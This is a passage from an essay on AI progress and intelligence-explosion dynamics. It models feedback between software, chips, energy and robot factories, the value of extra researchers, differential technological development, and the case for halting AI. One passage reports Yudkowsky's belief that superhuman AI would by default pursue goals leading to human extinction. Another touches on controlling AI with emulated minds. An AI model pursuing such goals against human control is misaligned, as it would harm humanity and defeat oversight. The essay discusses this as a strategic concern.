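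These percentages are the researchers' judgements. They leave out regulation and war, and apply only once AI and robots do all the relevant work. Forethought expects software to come first, because AI laboratories can watch their own staff at work and collect the data needed to automate that work. By contrast, much of the knowledge in chip-making passes from master to apprentice in companies that don't develop AI.

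Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation of the wider economy, based on trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led within six years to a mathematical singularity, where growth becomes infinite. Bottlenecks didn't change this result if automation of the remaining tasks advanced fast enough. If that is right, a little automation in many fields can contribute to an explosion that people would naturally credit to software.

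The simulation starts from full automation of software research, which nobody has achieved. Ord's point about generation times is also a reason to doubt that progress would become infinite, but not to doubt that it could be very fast for a decade.

History gives a better reason for caution. Hanson noted in *Fund UberTool?* that tools have always helped to improve one another. Now and then a set of tools improves especially quickly, but these "storms" usually run out, and he counted at most three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth. In terms of the matrix, most networks never exceed 1, or exceed it only until the easy gains run out, though the exceptions show that lasting growth is possible. Unlike earlier tools, AI could take over the researchers' part in every field of the network, but it is too early to know how far it will.

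### Chips, energy and nanotechnology

Chip design may now offer faster gains than its reputation suggests. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) cites measurements showing that three generations of manufacturing improvements, from the 12-nanometre process to the 3-nanometre one, make transformers run at most 2.9 times as fast. At the traditional pace of Moore's law, they would run eight times as fast. A specialised chip made with the old process can train models 2.2 times as fast as a general-purpose chip made with a newer one. Manufacturing a new design can also take three to four months with the old process, compared with six to nine with the newest.

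If AI can design specialised chips, the hardware loop could speed up without waiting for new factories. But the gain from specialisation is limited, because there is little left to improve once a chip closely fits its task. The evidence that AI can design chips also comes mostly from tests. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) reports that AI agents have learned to propose, repair and check designs since 2023, but that no evidence yet establishes that they can deliver working chips or make engineers more productive over the long term.

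Cheap energy would give progress only a one-time boost, unless AI improved energy technology in return. That boost could still be decisive if an electricity shortage were keeping the AI loop below its threshold. Energy also limits how far an explosion could go. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and a further billion-fold using all the sun's energy.

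Factories could also become a strong feedback loop. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which by the paper's estimate could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories, doubling about once a year, whereas the world's robots last took six years to double in number. The third stage is nanotechnology. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between two Forethought researchers, discusses why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. The one-year figure is tentative and assumes that AI already does all the thinking, so this loop would extend an explosion rather than start one.

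In 2000, Yudkowsky worried that nanotechnology would start an intelligence explosion, or end everything before one could start. As a fallback, he planned to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance. It would run on computers built from molecular parts, once people had them, and make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. He expected the Singularity to follow almost as soon as such computers existed.

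Physical limits allow large gains of this kind. Forethought estimates that present methods could make chips about 100 times better, and that the total improvement could reach a million times as chips approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. But nobody has built the general-purpose molecular machines that Yudkowsky expected by 2010. If they remain decades away, AI will help nanotechnology more than nanotechnology helps AI.

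### What one more researcher adds

A field can contribute most of the progress and still be a poor place to add another researcher. In the original matrix, a single 1 per cent gain in software eventually grows to 7.1 per cent, counting every later round, while a 1 per cent gain in hardware eventually adds 4.3 per cent to software. If the same money buys a 1 per cent gain in either field, software is the better investment. But if it buys 1 per cent in crowded software laboratories and 2 per cent in hardware, hardware is better, because the 2 per cent gain eventually adds 8.6 per cent to software.

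Real networks show the same tension between importance and crowding. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, used patent citations to trace which industries build on which others' inventions. They conclude that a planner who cares about long-term growth should put more research money into the industries at the centre of the network. The case is weaker for a country that receives many ideas from abroad, since it benefits from central research whether or not it pays for it. The case for funding AI is similarly weaker for a charity or a small government, because companies with far more money are already making the progress it would pay for.

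A hypothetical comparison with brain emulation shows how much crowding can matter. Suppose AI is ten years from the threshold and has 10,000 researchers, while emulation is fifty years away and has 500, which is about Zanichelli and colleagues' upper estimate for that field. Adding 100 people increases AI's workforce by 1 per cent and emulation's by 20 per cent. If λ is 0.6, AI research speeds up by 0.6 per cent and emulation research by 12 per cent. AI would then arrive about three weeks sooner and emulation about five years sooner.

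Those five years would not bring the explosion forward, because AI would still cross the threshold decades earlier. The extra emulation researchers matter only if their work also helps AI or if AI stalls. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI never crosses the threshold, the 100 people save six months on average by working on emulation and less than three weeks by working on AI. A small chance of AI stalling can therefore outweigh its large lead, although few people would value a year saved in the 2070s as much as one saved in the 2030s.

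Averages also hide large differences between people. Yudkowsky asked for an "excellent mind", and a researcher who discovered an architecture as important as the transformer would contribute far more than the 0.01% that a headcount suggests. But they would need a large laboratory's chips to test the idea, so their impact probably depends more on where they work than it would have in 1999.

### Sooner or safer

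An action that brings an explosion closer isn't necessarily desirable, as a calculation in Yudkowsky's plan shows. In it, one action gives a 50 per cent chance of a Singularity and a 30 per cent chance of nanotechnological war, while another gives a 45 per cent chance of a Singularity and a 20 per cent chance of war. If the war would be as bad as the Singularity would be good, the second action is better, even though it makes a Singularity less likely.

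This reasoning leads to the policy Bostrom calls "differential technological development," which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger, so that protection arrives before the threat. Yudkowsky's wish to see AI finished before nanotechnology was an early example, since he hoped a superhuman mind would prevent a nanotechnological war.

Some people have proposed developing brain emulation before AI for similar reasons. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, reviews the arguments. Emulated people might be faster and more numerous than ordinary people without being much more intelligent, so the transition could be slower and easier to control. AI would probably still follow, but the second transition would be less abrupt in a world that already had many fast minds, and those minds would be closer in ability to the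 AI they had to control. One drawback the notes list is that a slower transition makes it more likely that several powers share control.

A policy of speeding up safer fields has to account for the links between fields, since both brain research and more able scientists could improve AI. Speeding up a safer field reduces the danger only if it contributes slowly or weakly to progress in the dangerous one.

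Yudkowsky later turned against his own plan because he came to believe that an AI more intelligent than people would by default have goals that led to human extinction, and that nobody knew how to prevent this. His institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI worldwide. He and the institute favour enhancing human intelligence, in the hope that more able people could eventually learn to build AI safely. He still considers AI fast and important, but the speed that once made him favour building it is now his reason for wanting to stop it.

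The most common objection to a halt is that some country or company would carry on in secret. Yudkowsky's own rules from 2000 support this objection, because he advised assuming that at least one member of any large group will take the undesirable action. But a halt is more practical now than it would have been in 1999, because his premise about cost has failed. Training a frontier model takes a vast data centre and chips from a handful of factories, whereas nobody could police every desktop computer and compiler.

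That advantage could shrink. If training efficiency kept tripling each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two in ten years. But Gundlach and colleagues found that gains at small scale came to less than a hundredfold over eleven years, which suggests that the number of chips needed would fall much more slowly for anyone without large machines. At that rate, the same run would still need more than 1,000 chips after ten years. A ban that also covered research would slow the decline further, but research is harder to inspect than a data centre.

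A halt would also have to last a long time. Children conceived next year with the help of embryo selection would start work in the early 2050s, and stronger methods would take longer. Critics can add that each year of delay would mean deaths that better medicine might have prevented, and would leave the world exposed to other dangers. Yudkowsky once made the argument about other dangers, when he thought nanotechnology left no time to wait. Supporters of a halt answer that extinction would be worse than any delay, so the disagreement depends mostly on how likely each side thinks extinction is.

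If a halt to AI development did hold, speeding up other fields would matter more than speeding up AI. Extra money for AI laboratories would not speed up AI, while making iterated embryo selection work five years earlier could bring more intelligent people, and whatever they chose to build, five years closer.
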